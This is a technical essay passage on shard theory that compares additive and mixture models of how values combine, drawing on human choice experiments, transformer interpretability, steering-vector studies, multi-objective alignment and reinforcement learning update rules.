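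A weighted sum of values and a mixture of policies are hard to tell apart when preferences are weak, as in the example of the friendship shard's half-open gate. Near a probability of one half, the softmax for two options is almost linear, with p ≈ 1/2 + x/4 for log-odds x, so averaging two log-odds and then converting the result to a probability gives nearly the same answer as converting each and then averaging. The table shows the probability of pressing when a cue and learned value each have a weight of one half.

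| Log-odds from cue alone | Log-odds from learning alone | Weighted sum of values | Mixture of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| +0.5 | −1 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| +2 | +4 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| +2 | −4 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

In the second row, an experimenter would need more than 15,000 choices for the difference to reach two standard errors, while in the last row a few dozen might be enough. The original two-step task is poorly suited to detecting the difference. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out that the task gives people little incentive to plan, which suggests that the planned values of the options are usually close together. The two formulas coincide when those values are close.

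A strong conflict between the cue and the learned preference is therefore the better test. Training could create one by strengthening the learned preference while the reward the cue signals stays the same. Under a weighted sum with constant weights, a strong enough learned preference outweighs the cue, and errors almost disappear. Under a mixture in which the cue controls 20% of trials and always prompts a press, people keep pressing on at least 20% of the trials where they should hold still. Dorfman and Gershman found that the bias toward pressing declined over training. That rules out a mixture with constant weights if the learned preference was already strong early on, but a mixture whose weights shift toward learning would also show the decline.

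When two influences of equal strength agree, they reinforce each other under the plain sum, in which weights need not total 1, but not under either formula in the table. As in the maze, testing for this difference requires measuring each influence alone.

Random errors make all of these tests harder to interpret. Most models in the 2012 comparison treat a share of choices as coin tosses, which makes them small mixtures. Suppose two influences each add 2 to the log-odds, and 10% of choices are coin tosses. The observed log-odds are 1.68 with either influence and 2.65 with both, so the interaction contrast is −0.71, even though the influences add in the other 90% of choices. If the influences took turns and there were no coin tosses, the contrast would be −2. Researchers need trials with an obviously correct answer to estimate the random share separately.

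Response times offer another test, since agreement between influences should speed up decisions only if their evidence accumulates together. If the influences instead take turns, the observed distribution of response times is the mixture w · f₁(t) + (1 − w) · f₂(t), where f₁ and f₂ are the distributions under each influence and w is the weight on the first. At any time where f₁ and f₂ are equal, the mixture has the same height for every w, so curves from conditions that differ only in w must all cross at that point.

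The go/no-go task can't supply such data. Holding still has no response time, and the picture appears at least 1.25 seconds before the circle, so people may have decided before timing begins. A version with two buttons and an immediate response would avoid both problems, but it would no longer test whether threats suppress action altogether.

### Reusing old policies for new goals

Generalized policy improvement, which compares stored policies, has also been tested in people. *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans* (Tomov, Schulz and Gershman, 2021) used a two-step task in which outcomes had several features and the reward for each feature kept changing. It compared people's choices with those of an agent that reuses old policies, an agent that generalises values across tasks, a planner and a habit learner. In three exploratory experiments and a large preregistered one, the participants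 who learned the task behaved most like the agent that reuses policies.

In an invented example, three doors lead to (coffee, food) amounts of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7). During training, sometimes only coffee has value and sometimes only food does, so the best door is always the first or the second. Then both become worth 1 per unit. A planner picks the third door, for a total of 14, and so does an agent that adds a coffee shard's values to a food shard's values. A person who keeps only the policies that were best in training picks one of the first two doors, for a total of 10.

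The prediction depends on which policies people keep. In the follow-up experiment reported in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, an agent that compared every policy it had experienced in training would have chosen exactly as a planner would. Its choices differed from a planner's only when the researchers limited it to policies that had been optimal in training. In the example, someone who remembered trying the third door would choose it under either account.

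Policy reuse combines adding with taking turns. A person counts both coffee and food when working out what an old policy is worth today, so the goals add, but the action comes from a single old policy. A researcher who looked only for a weighted sum or only for a mixture of goals would miss this possibility.

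## Whether added influences stay independent in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its architecture adds up the contributions of its parts, and researchers can edit its internal activations, as Mini and colleagues did with the maze network. The additive model could therefore describe how a language model computes its choices, as well as which choices it makes.

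### Logits as a sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds two outputs to it. One comes from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and the other comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on the current position alone. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write out the resulting logits, which in simplified notation are

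z(a) = (1/σ) · Σ_j c_j · u_a

Here c_j is what part j adds to the stream at the last position, u_a is a fixed list of weights for token a, and σ is the root-mean-square size of the finished stream. Each part gives every token a score, as a shard does with its preference term, and the same rescaling then applies to all the scores.

Attention acts something like a gate. A head's output is Σ_k A_k · v_k, where v_k is information from earlier position k and the attention weights A_k are non-negative and sum to 1. A weight near 0 mostly blocks information from that position. Within one head, raising one weight lowers the others, but each head has its own weights.

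As in any network that ends in a linear layer, the parts may not act independently even though their contributions sum, because each c_j may depend on what earlier parts wrote to the stream. McGrath and colleagues therefore distinguish a part's direct effect, which is the change in the logits when every other part's output stays fixed, from its total effect, which includes the resulting changes in later parts' outputs. Direct effects add by construction as long as σ is fixed, but the additive model needs total effects to add.

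### Adding up a fact

The best-known evidence for addition comes from Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*. They studied how Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They used 106 prompts covering ten relations, all of which the model could answer, and found four mechanisms:

- Subject heads read the subject and raise facts about it, whatever the question. One such head still raises "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan comes from.
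- Relation heads read the words "is in the country of" and raise many countries, without favouring the right one.
- Mixed heads read both.
- MLPs raise many answers of the right kind.

The model answers "Italy" because Italy is both associated with the Colosseum and a country. Subject heads contributed 18% of the correct answer's final logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These figures leave out several components that lower the logit.

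Chughtai and colleagues explain the principle with a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit of "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant of 1.5 favours "false". The log-odds of "true" are therefore 0.5 for 12, −0.5 for 8 or 9, and −1.5 for 7. The most likely answer is "true" only when both circuits respond, so someone who recorded only that answer would see a strong interaction between the circuits, even though their effects on the log-odds add exactly.

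To check that all four mechanisms matter, the researchers cut each one's direct path to the logits and measured the increase in loss (the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer). The table gives the increase for three relations.

| Relation | Original loss | No subject heads | No relation heads | No mixed heads | No MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
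| Is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

Each mechanism contributes, though how much varies greatly with the question. But cutting only the direct path leaves out how later parts react. Chughtai and colleagues chose this method because removing a head entirely makes other parts compensate. Their definition of "additive" requires several different parts to directly raise the correct answer's score and to jointly favour that answer. This allows any amount of interaction further upstream.

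Added influences can interact in a language model. One attention head in Pythia-6.9b attended only to the words for the relation between player and sport, yet it raised the logit of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When researchers blocked attention from those words to the subject (the player's name), the head raised the same sports for every player. The subject had therefore changed the relation's contribution before either reached the logits. If the subject and the relation were shards, the relation's preference term would depend on the subject.

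### Compensation after a part is removed

McGrath and colleagues measured how later layers react to a change in an earlier one, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then compared every later layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer before and after. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more than in the intact network, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which usually lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

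Suppose head A adds 1 to the logit of the right answer, and a later head B adds nothing while A is working but 0.7 when A is missing. A alone raises the logit by 1, B alone by 0.7, and both together by 1, so the interaction contrast is −0.7. The contrast is also −0.7 if B instead always subtracts 0.7 times whatever A adds, since A alone then raises the logit by 1, B alone by 0, and both together by 0.3. In both cases, removing A while B is present lowers the logit by only 0.3.

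Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single attention heads and ordinary text, running a million tokens through Pythia-1B. They found that models of several families and sizes compensated for the removal of a head, but the compensation was incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, later parts of the model made up for most of the loss on some tokens and little on others, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

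Part of the compensation came from the rescaling itself. Removing a head usually makes the finished stream smaller, so σ falls to some σ′ and every remaining contribution counts for more:

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · z + (σ/σ′) · change in direct effect

If a token's logit is 15 and removing a head that contributed 0.5 lowers σ by 2%, the logit drops by only about 0.2. This rescaling doesn't require any later part of the model to detect that the head is missing. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it explains up to about 30% of the compensation on average, and treat the number as a rough guide.

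The shared rescaling also acts as a temperature that any influence can change. Suppose a shard adds a vector that is half as long as the rest of the stream, at right angles to it, and favours neither of two tokens. The stream's length grows by a factor of √1.25, or about 1.12, so log-odds of 4 between those tokens shrink to about 3.6. In the additive model, this shard would leave the log-odds unchanged.

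One part of a model can compensate for another without any interaction between shards, because a shard may consist of several parts. If heads A and B both belong to a friendship shard and B takes over when A is removed, the shard's total influence stays nearly the same and may still add independently to the influence of other shards. These experiments would be evidence against independent shards if removing one goal's influence changed how much another goal contributed, but McGrath and colleagues, like Rushing and Nanda, removed layers and heads without sorting them by goal.

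### Corrections in the intact network

Ablation puts a network into states that it never reaches in normal use, so its reactions might be artefacts. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for similar reactions in ordinary runs. For each pair of layers, they measured the cosine similarity of the layers' additions to the stream. This is 1 when the additions point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In five of seven families of open models (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers partly opposed each other, with an average similarity of about −0.2, but layers further apart mostly did not. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern, and in the OLMo models it developed gradually during pretraining.

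To test for a causal link, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size. The opposition from the next layer grew almost in proportion. They then approximated the next layer by a matrix J, so that a small change Δ in its input changes its output by JΔ and leaves Δ + JΔ in the residual stream. Along the main directions of the first layer's output, adding JΔ typically either cancelled Δ almost completely or increased it by about half.

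Influences still add under this correction if J stays the same, because the surviving part of two influences together is Δ₁ + Δ₂ + J(Δ₁ + Δ₂), the sum of what survives of each. Measuring the direct effect at one layer would give the wrong size for an influence, but the interaction contrast would still be zero. Addition fails if J changes with the inputs or if the correction has a limit. Patrawala and colleagues report that the correction weakens once the first layer exceeds twice its normal strength. In an extreme case, the next layer would cancel an influence up to a size of 2 and leave the rest. Two influences of size 2 in the same direction would then each have no effect alone but an effect of 2 together, so the interaction contrast would be +2.

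Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this limit might explain why researchers sometimes have to amplify a feature to ten times its largest natural value before a model's behaviour changes. Both this explanation and their broader idea, that one layer produces candidate features and the next filters out the wrong ones, are conjectures.

### Steering several traits at once

When researchers add two steering vectors to the same layer, the vectors sum exactly, so only the model's response can fail to be additive, as in the maze network. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) tried this with Llama 2 7B Chat in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They steered for five behaviours: short-sightedness, wealth seeking, sycophancy about politics, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. They measured how often the model's answers to two-option questions matched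 each behaviour.

One experiment merged the five vectors into one, in eight ways that varied by whether the vectors were averaged or summed, whether they were weighted, and whether the result was added or subtracted. Only short-sightedness still changed substantially in the intended direction. Adding the merged vector generally made the model less opposed to immigration, and subtracting it made the model more opposed. Another experiment applied all five vectors at the same strength, each at its own layer from 11 to 15. Short-sightedness and wealth seeking responded about as well as they did to their own vectors alone, while agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded more weakly and erratically. Sycophancy barely responded even to its own vector.

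The researchers had expected vectors at neighbouring layers to interfere with one another, so the second result weakly supports addition. But the comparison changes both the layers and the strength of each vector, since an unweighted average of five vectors reduces each to a fifth of its strength. The merged vector's failure is also not clear evidence of interaction, because vectors for different traits overlap.

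*ORBIT* (2026) reports overlapping vectors at layer 14 of the model it examines. The cosine similarity is −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". If both vectors in a pair have length 1, their sum extends only 0.55 along each vector's own direction for concise and expert, and 1.46 for casual and empathetic. Steering toward both concise and expert therefore produces less of each trait than steering toward that trait alone. If the response is linear, however, this interference is not an interaction, because the expert vector alone would also lower conciseness by 0.45. The joint effect then equals the sum of the separate effects, and the contrast is zero.

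Overlap between vectors is predictable, so designers can correct for it. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes several ways to combine vectors, including removing the second vector's component along the first. For "concise" and "expert", this restores the concise direction to its full strength of 1 but reduces the expert direction from 0.55 to 0.35. A theorem in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) covers vectors that point in similar directions. If the overlap is α and the first vector has full strength, a strength of about 1 − α for the second, plus an error term, is enough to express both traits.

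*PERSONA* (2026) has the clearest result in favour of addition. It added vectors for "inventive" and "nervous", two nearly unrelated traits. The table gives the scores for each trait.

| Steering | Inventive | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 |
| That trait's vector alone | 88.4 | 45.6 |
| Both vectors | 87.9 | 44.8 |

Each trait kept nearly all of its gain. But this is one favourable pair, and the contrast also depends on how much each vector alone changes the other trait.

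*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), a wider survey, found a less orderly pattern. It tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in one open model, at a single layer and at the largest steering strength. The survey divides the traits into "natural" ones, which the model already tends to show, and "steerable" ones, which a steering vector can bring out. A pair is constructive if the model shows both traits, dominant if one suppresses the other, and destructive if both weaken.

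| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

At least one trait was weakened in 107 of the 171 pairs. The dominant pairs are consistent with a winner-take-all rule, but also with the additive model if the traits favour opposite words and one has the stronger preference. Destructive pairs could come from opposed vectors or from the shared rescaling. A network's response is also least likely to be proportional at the largest strength. A better test would measure the log-odds of particular tokens under the four conditions proposed for the maze network, at several strengths. Overlap between the vectors would leave the contrast among the four conditions at zero at every strength, while a saturating response would make it grow with strength.

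*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) attributes the trouble with combining vectors to a real interaction, in which the first vector moves the activations away from the states the second was made for. Something similar happens when changes are added to the weights. *Personality Vector* (2025) merged parameter changes, one for each personality trait, and found similarities above 0.3 among them, perhaps because each also taught the model to converse in character. Randomly deleting part of each change and rescaling the rest made the combined traits easier to control.

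### An explicit gate

Ordinary steering applies a vector to every input, so a vector that causes refusals makes the model refuse harmless requests as well. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a switch:

h′ = h + f(s) · α · v

The behaviour vector v causes refusal, and a second vector c represents a type of prompt. The value s is the cosine similarity between the internal state h and its projection onto c. The function f is 1 if s exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. When v was applied to every prompt, a small Qwen model declined to name two countries that use the euro. When f controlled whether v was applied, the model answered that question and still refused to write a story that romanticises suicide.

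This is the additive model's gate times preference, except that the sum happens inside the network instead of at the logits. Unlike the simplest version, the method adds the vector at every later step once the condition is met during a response, so the gate stays open after its cue is gone. Several conditions can also share one gate through an "or" rule, so a second cue adds nothing if the first has already opened it. In the earlier doughnut example, that would be an extreme case of repeated cues counting for less.

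The experiment shows that researchers can install a gated influence, but the network did not learn this gate. Even installed influences might not be independent of each other. Suppose the similarity is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.28. Adding another steering vector at the same layer before the check, half as long as h and at right angles to both h and c, lowers the similarity to 0.30/1.12 = 0.27. The gate then closes, although the second vector has nothing to do with refusal.

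### Adding rewards instead of activations

Addition also appears in the theory of training. Suppose designers score a whole response y with several rewards r_i(y), such as one for helpfulness and one for brevity, and want to improve a base model without moving far from it. They can look for the policy π that maximises

E_π[Σ_i w_i r_i(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_base)

Here w_i is the weight on each reward and β is the price of departing from the base model. Define

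π*(y) = π_base(y) · exp(Σ_i w_i r_i(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Writing the divergence as the average of ln π − ln π_base and substituting shows that the objective equals β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at its best when π = π*, so π* is the optimal policy. In the log-odds between two complete responses, each reward contributes its own term. This is the additive model with responses as actions, the base model as baseline and w_i/β as gates.

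A model trained on reward i alone, at the same price β, ends up with π_i proportional to π_base · exp(r_i/β). Solving for the exponential and substituting gives

π* ∝ π_base^(1 − Σ_i w_i) · Π_i π_i^w_i

If the weights sum to 1, the base model cancels out, leaving a weighted product of experts. If they sum to more than 1, the base model enters with a negative exponent, which avoids counting it several times. For example, suppose the base model gives one response log-odds of 1 over another, and two rewards score both responses equally. The models trained on each reward then also give log-odds of 1. Multiplying their policies gives log-odds of 2, or a probability of 0.88, while the correct formula subtracts the base model's log-odds once and gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, or a probability of 0.73.

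*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) uses models trained for separate objectives in this way. Its algorithm takes a reference model, several policies and a set of preference weights, and builds a response token by token, so a user can change the weights without retraining. It keeps up to K partial responses at a time and scores each as it grows.

How good this is as an approximation depends on whether the system searches for the best response or samples one. When the weights sum to 1, the logarithm of the product for a whole response is

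Σ_t Σ_i w_i ln π_i(y_t | y₁ … y_{t−1})

A search that adds up these token scores therefore ranks complete responses exactly as π* does, without needing a normaliser. It can still miss the best response if the opening of that response drops out of the K candidates early.

Sampling one token at a time is less accurate because it follows the step rule instead of the path rule. Let Z_t be the normaliser at step t, which is smaller when the policies disagree more. Sampling gives each response a probability equal to the exact product divided by Z₁ · Z₂ · …, so it favours responses along which the policies disagree. If Z_t is 0.99 at each of 200 tokens in one response and 1 throughout another, sampling overstates the odds of the first against the second by a factor of 1/0.99²⁰⁰, or about 7.5. With 20 tokens, the factor is about 1.2. There is no error if Z₁ · Z₂ · … is the same for every response.

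Like the divergence correction, the derivation requires fully optimal policies and fixed weights. Any error in ln π_i is multiplied by w_i in the combined log-odds. A gate that depends only on the prompt keeps the weights fixed, but one that opens halfway through a response does not.

A single model trained to the optimum on the weighted sum of rewards would have exactly the policy π*, whether or not its layers computed each reward's influence separately. So even if two rewards add in a model's log-odds between responses, the model may not have a shard for each.

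## How reinforcement changes shards under each model

The models so far mostly describe agents that already have shards, but shard theory is mainly a claim about how shards form. According to the forum page *Shard Theory*, a shard that is reinforced becomes more likely to trigger again on similar inputs. The introductory overview *Shard Theory* adds that a computation becomes more durable by steering the agent into further reinforcement. Each formal model turns these claims into a specific learning rule once the training method is fixed.

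The simplest method is the policy gradient, which raises the probability of rewarded actions. After the agent takes action a in situation s, every parameter θ changes by

Δθ = α · δ · ∂ ln π(a|s) / ∂θ

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the reward minus the reward the agent expected. The derivative measures how fast the log-probability of the action rises as θ increases.

### When shards add

In the additive model, the logit of action b contains the term g_i · u_i(s,b). Raising gate i therefore raises ln π(a|s) through the logit of a and lowers it through the softmax denominator. The two effects give

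Δg_i = α · δ · [u_i(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) · u_i(s,b)]

The sum is the shard's average preference under the current policy. A better result than expected strengthens every shard whose preference for the chosen action was above its average and weakens every shard whose preference was below it. It does not change indifferent shards.

The preference terms change as well:

Δu_i(s,b) = α · δ · g_i · [1 if b = a, otherwise 0, minus π(b|s)]

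Reinforcement changes both a shard's gate and its contribution, but it leaves the shard's preferences unchanged while the gate is 0. Whether reinforcement can open a closed gate depends on how the network computes the gate. If the gate passes through a ReLU, it gets no update while closed, so some other change has to activate the shard before reward can strengthen it.

Under these formulas, the same reward strengthens established shards more than weak ones. Suppose a choice has two options and shard i adds g·u to the log-odds of the rewarded one. The gate's update is proportional to u and the preference's to g, so for small updates the shard's contribution grows in proportion to g² + u². A shard with g = u = 1 therefore gains 100 times as much as one with g = u = 0.1.

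The same formula also defines "similar inputs". If the gate is a weighted sum of cues x_k(s), each 1 when present and 0 when absent, an update in situation s changes the gate in another situation s′ in proportion to the number of cues they share. For example, if a reward arrives when three cues are present, the gate in a situation with two of them changes by two thirds as much as in the rewarded situation. In a real network the cues are internal features, which therefore determine which situations count as similar.

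### Blocking

With two options, and u = 1 for the rewarded action and 0 for the other, the gate's update reduces to α · δ · (1 − p), where p is the probability of the rewarded action. Every active shard gets the same update, which shrinks as the action becomes more likely. The factor 1 − p is 0.50 at p = 0.50 and 0.02 at p = 0.98.

Animals show a similar effect, called blocking. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise preceded a shock, then presented the noise and a light together before the shock. Afterwards the light alone hardly frightened them, although it had reliably preceded the shock. The standard explanation is the Rescorla–Wagner rule of 1972, in which one shared prediction error updates the associations of all the cues present. Training with the noise had already removed that error, so the light gained little association with the shock.

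For example, in the additive model, an animal that presses a lever for food might have one shard for a tone and another for a light. If α · δ = 1 and both gates start at 0, ten rewarded presses with both cues present raise each gate to about 1.5, and the light alone then produces a press with probability 0.82. If earlier training has already raised the tone's gate to 4, the same ten presses raise the light's gate from 0 to only 0.16, and the light alone produces a press with probability 0.54.

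Blocking in a policy-gradient learner has two possible causes. The response may already be near certain, so that little is learned whatever the size of the reward, or the agent may subtract its expected reward, so that δ falls to 0. This example isolates the first cause by holding δ constant. Kamin's experiments point to the second, since a stronger shock in the later stage, which would increase δ, restored learning about the light.

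The comparison with conditioning is disputed. *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* jokes in a footnote that much of shard theory reinvents behaviourism for agents programmed to obey it. A commenter replied that behaviourism is wrong and that shard-theoretic analyses differ from it in important ways. Blocking follows from any shared error, so it doesn't depend on who is right.

### When shards take turns

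In a mixture, the weights w_i come from a softmax over gate scores h_i. Differentiating the logarithm of Σ_j w_j · π_j(a|s) gives

Δh_i = α · δ · (ρ_i − w_i), where ρ_i = w_i · π_i(a|s) / Σ_j w_j · π_j(a|s)

ρ_i is the shard's responsibility, the probability that it was in control given the action that followed. A reward raises a shard's gate score if the shard's responsibility exceeds its weight, which happens exactly when the shard gives the action a higher probability than the whole mixture does. The responsibilities and the weights each sum to 1, so the changes in gate scores sum to zero, and a reward can't raise them all.

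In the earlier choice between dinner, the desk and coffee, with the two shards weighted equally, a rewarded dinner gives the friendship shard a responsibility of 0.986. Its gate score rises by 0.486 and the work shard's falls by the same amount. Each shard's own policy is updated in proportion to its responsibility, so the friendship shard also gets 98.6% of the learning within the shards.

The table shows the changes in the gates for the additive model (both gates at 1) and in the gate scores for the mixture model (equal weights) when α · δ = 1. Gates and gate scores are on different scales, so only the signs and the pattern within each model are comparable.

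| Rewarded action | Friendship, additive | Work, additive | Friendship, mixture | Work, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner | +1.06 | −3.19 | +0.49 | −0.49 |
| Coffee | +0.18 | +0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Desk | −3.19 | +1.06 | −0.49 | +0.49 |

Rewarding the compromise action, coffee, strengthens both shards in the additive model. In the mixture model, it leaves the gate unchanged because both shards give coffee the same probability, 0.29, so the action is no evidence of which shard selected it. The probability of coffee still increases within each shard.

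Mixtures also show blocking, but through a different mechanism. Suppose the tone and light shards always press, and a default policy presses half the time. If the tone shard already has a weight of 0.95 and the other two have 0.025 each, a rewarded press raises the light shard's gate score by only 0.0003, because the tone shard is responsible for nearly every press. If the tone shard instead starts at 0.025 and the default policy at 0.95, the rise is 0.023, about 70 times as large. Finding blocking in an agent therefore doesn't show which of the two models describes the agent.

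Value-based shards needn't block each other if each updates its own Q-function from its own reward, as in Russell and Zimdars's agent, because each then has its own prediction error. A juice shard that predicts its juice perfectly doesn't change the friendship shard's error, so blocking occurs only among cues that feed the same shard.

### Cooperating and competing experts

The difference between the two rules is older than shard theory. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, asked how several small networks, called experts, could divide a task among themselves with a gating network. Earlier systems had blended the experts' outputs and penalised the error of the blend:

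E = ‖d − Σ_i p_i o_i‖²

Here d is the correct output, o_i is the output of expert i and p_i is its weight. To reduce this error, each expert has to cancel the error the others leave. A change in one expert changes the targets of the others, so the experts cooperate, and the system tends to use many of them for each case. The same applies to additive shards, because they all learn from one shared error.

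Jacobs and colleagues wanted experts that compete, so they treated the gate as choosing one expert at random and used

E = −ln Σ_i p_i · exp(−½ ‖d − o_i‖²)

The new error is the mixture's negative log-probability with Gaussian experts. Each expert now has to produce the whole answer, and its error is weighted by its responsibility. Suppose two experts have equal weights p_i and are 2 and 3 units away from the correct output. Weighting their errors by p_i alone would move the worse expert faster. With the new error, the responsibilities are 0.92 and 0.08, so the better expert moves about eight times as fast and becomes a specialist.

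The task was to distinguish four vowels by two resonant frequencies of the voice, with 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. The table gives averages over 25 runs, each stopped at the same training error.

| System | Test accuracy | Passes through the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 4 competing experts | 90% | 1,124 |
| 8 competing experts | 90% | 1,083 |
| One network, 6 hidden units | 90% | 2,209 |
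| One network, 12 hidden units | 90% | 2,435 |

The experts learned in about half the time that single networks took, and they split the vowels into two overlapping pairs. In every run, all but two or three experts ended with weights of effectively zero. Jacobs and colleagues compared the system only with single networks, not with cooperating experts, so their case against cooperation rests on the error functions.

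A later re-run, cybertronai's *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, reproduced the split and again lost two of four experts, but it did not reproduce the speed advantage. Over five runs, the mixture needed 22 passes to reach 90% accuracy and a single network of equal size needed 12, although the mixture's final accuracy was higher (92.8% against 90.1%). cybertronai attributes the difference in speed to richer input in the original, but the original also used only two frequencies. The re-run used a different training procedure and stopping point, either of which might have contributed.

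If shards are modeled as experts, competition between them produces clean specialists but tends to leave only as many in use as the task needs. A shard whose weight has reached zero gets no responsibility, which is the share of credit that scales each expert's learning, so it cannot recover through reinforcement.

### Which rule fits shard theory

The claim that rewarded shards trigger more readily fits both rules, except that a shard active before a reward gains only if it favoured the action more than the agent as a whole did. In the juice and friendship stories, one reward also strengthens several thoughts at once. In the overview's example, a baby's random crying brings a lollipop close enough to trigger reaching for it, and credit assignment then strengthens both the crying and the reaching. Either model allows this because the crying and the reaching happen at different steps. If the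 influences act on the same choice, only the additive rule can strengthen all of them.

The mixture model better fits Chan's example of a sweet-eating shard that loses its share of control while a health shard keeps the person away from the shop. In the mixture, a shard's weight falls whenever another shard's action earns a reward in a situation they share. In the additive model, an inactive shard with a ReLU gate doesn't change.

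*peligrietzer's shortform* gives a clearer test case for the claim that established shards shape later learning. A hypothetical person tries ketamine before studying mathematics and finds the drug rewarding, but also learns what taking it implies, which a powerful shard opposes. One reward creates only a weak shard, so the old shard should prevail, and the person can explore without much risk of drifting into new values.

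The additive model supports this argument. During the first attempt, the person didn't yet know the implications of the action, so the powerful old shard contributed nothing to its log-odds and the reward didn't weaken that shard. If the new shard adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a repeat and the old one now subtracts 6, the probability of a repeat is 0.004. The old shard is protected because repeats are rare, but each rewarded repeat would weaken it in proportion to its opposition, as a rewarded dinner weakens the work shard in the table.

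A mixture offers much less protection, because the other shards can't veto the action. If the new shard has a weight of 0.02 and always selects the action, the person repeats it at least 2% of the time. Each rewarded repeat gives the new shard almost all the credit. With α · δ = 0.5, one rewarded repeat raises its weight from 0.02 to 0.05.

### Shards as directions in parameter updates

All of this assumes that the modeller already knows which parameters belong to which shard. Jacob Drori's *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* (2025) instead proposes training a sparse autoencoder on parameter updates and calling each direction it learns a shard. Two updates count as similar if they fall in the same cluster, and an update can belong to several clusters.

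Size is the first obstacle. For a model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, one update takes 16 gigabytes and 10,000 updates take 160 terabytes. An autoencoder with only 1,000 components would need about 16 trillion parameters. Drori suggests studying a subset of the model's parameters, training the autoencoder alongside the model with a small buffer of recent updates, and using low-rank approximations for the autoencoder's components.

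The other obstacle is that rebuilding each update may take too many components. Drori hopes it won't, based on *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). They compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of individual weights had not changed. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Two reinforcement learning runs with different random seeds also shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

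Training on text the model already finds likely seems to leave most weights unchanged. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 69% to 91% of weights unchanged, while a preference-based method applied to unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. The factor 1 − p predicts roughly this pattern, although Mukherjee and colleagues offer the explanation as a conjecture.

But few changed weights doesn't mean few changed directions. The changes were spread over almost every weight matrix, and their rank was above 99% of the maximum, so they didn't lie in a small subspace. Later work also shows that rounding creates much of the apparent sparsity:

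- The 16-bit format these models use drops any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size, according to *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026). A weight of 0.05 that moves by one millionth per step would need about 200 steps in the same direction to register.
- Small changes still build up in the full-precision copy that training keeps, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) notes that the full-precision update can be nearly dense while about 99% of the rounded weights stay the same.
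- *The Path Not Taken* (2025) calls the fixed tolerance that Mukherjee and colleagues used unreliable. With a measure suited to the format, it still finds 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised training.

The two kinds of training therefore still differ, but the difference may mostly reflect the size of the changes. The part that rounding discards also matters. In the rounding study's test on 64 logic puzzles, one full-precision step raised the model's score from 0.17 to 0.84, while the rounded copy's score did not change.

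Both learning rules weaken some shards while strengthening others, but the strengths in a sparse autoencoder are usually non-negative, so one shard might need two components, one for each direction of change. If a mixture's rewards always strengthened the friendship shard and weakened the work shard together, the autoencoder could learn both changes as a single component, and neither shard would appear separately.

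The closest thing to a test uses supervised training. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) took a 4-billion-parameter model with a small trainable adapter and computed the update that each of 5,000 training examples would produce, compressing each update to 6,800 numbers to make storage manageable. Rosser then learned 500 recurring directions and scored each by the average cosine similarity of the updates it contributed to most. Only 43 scored above 0.1. The five highest-scoring directions corresponded to types of task, such as short factual questions, grammar correction and simple arithmetic.

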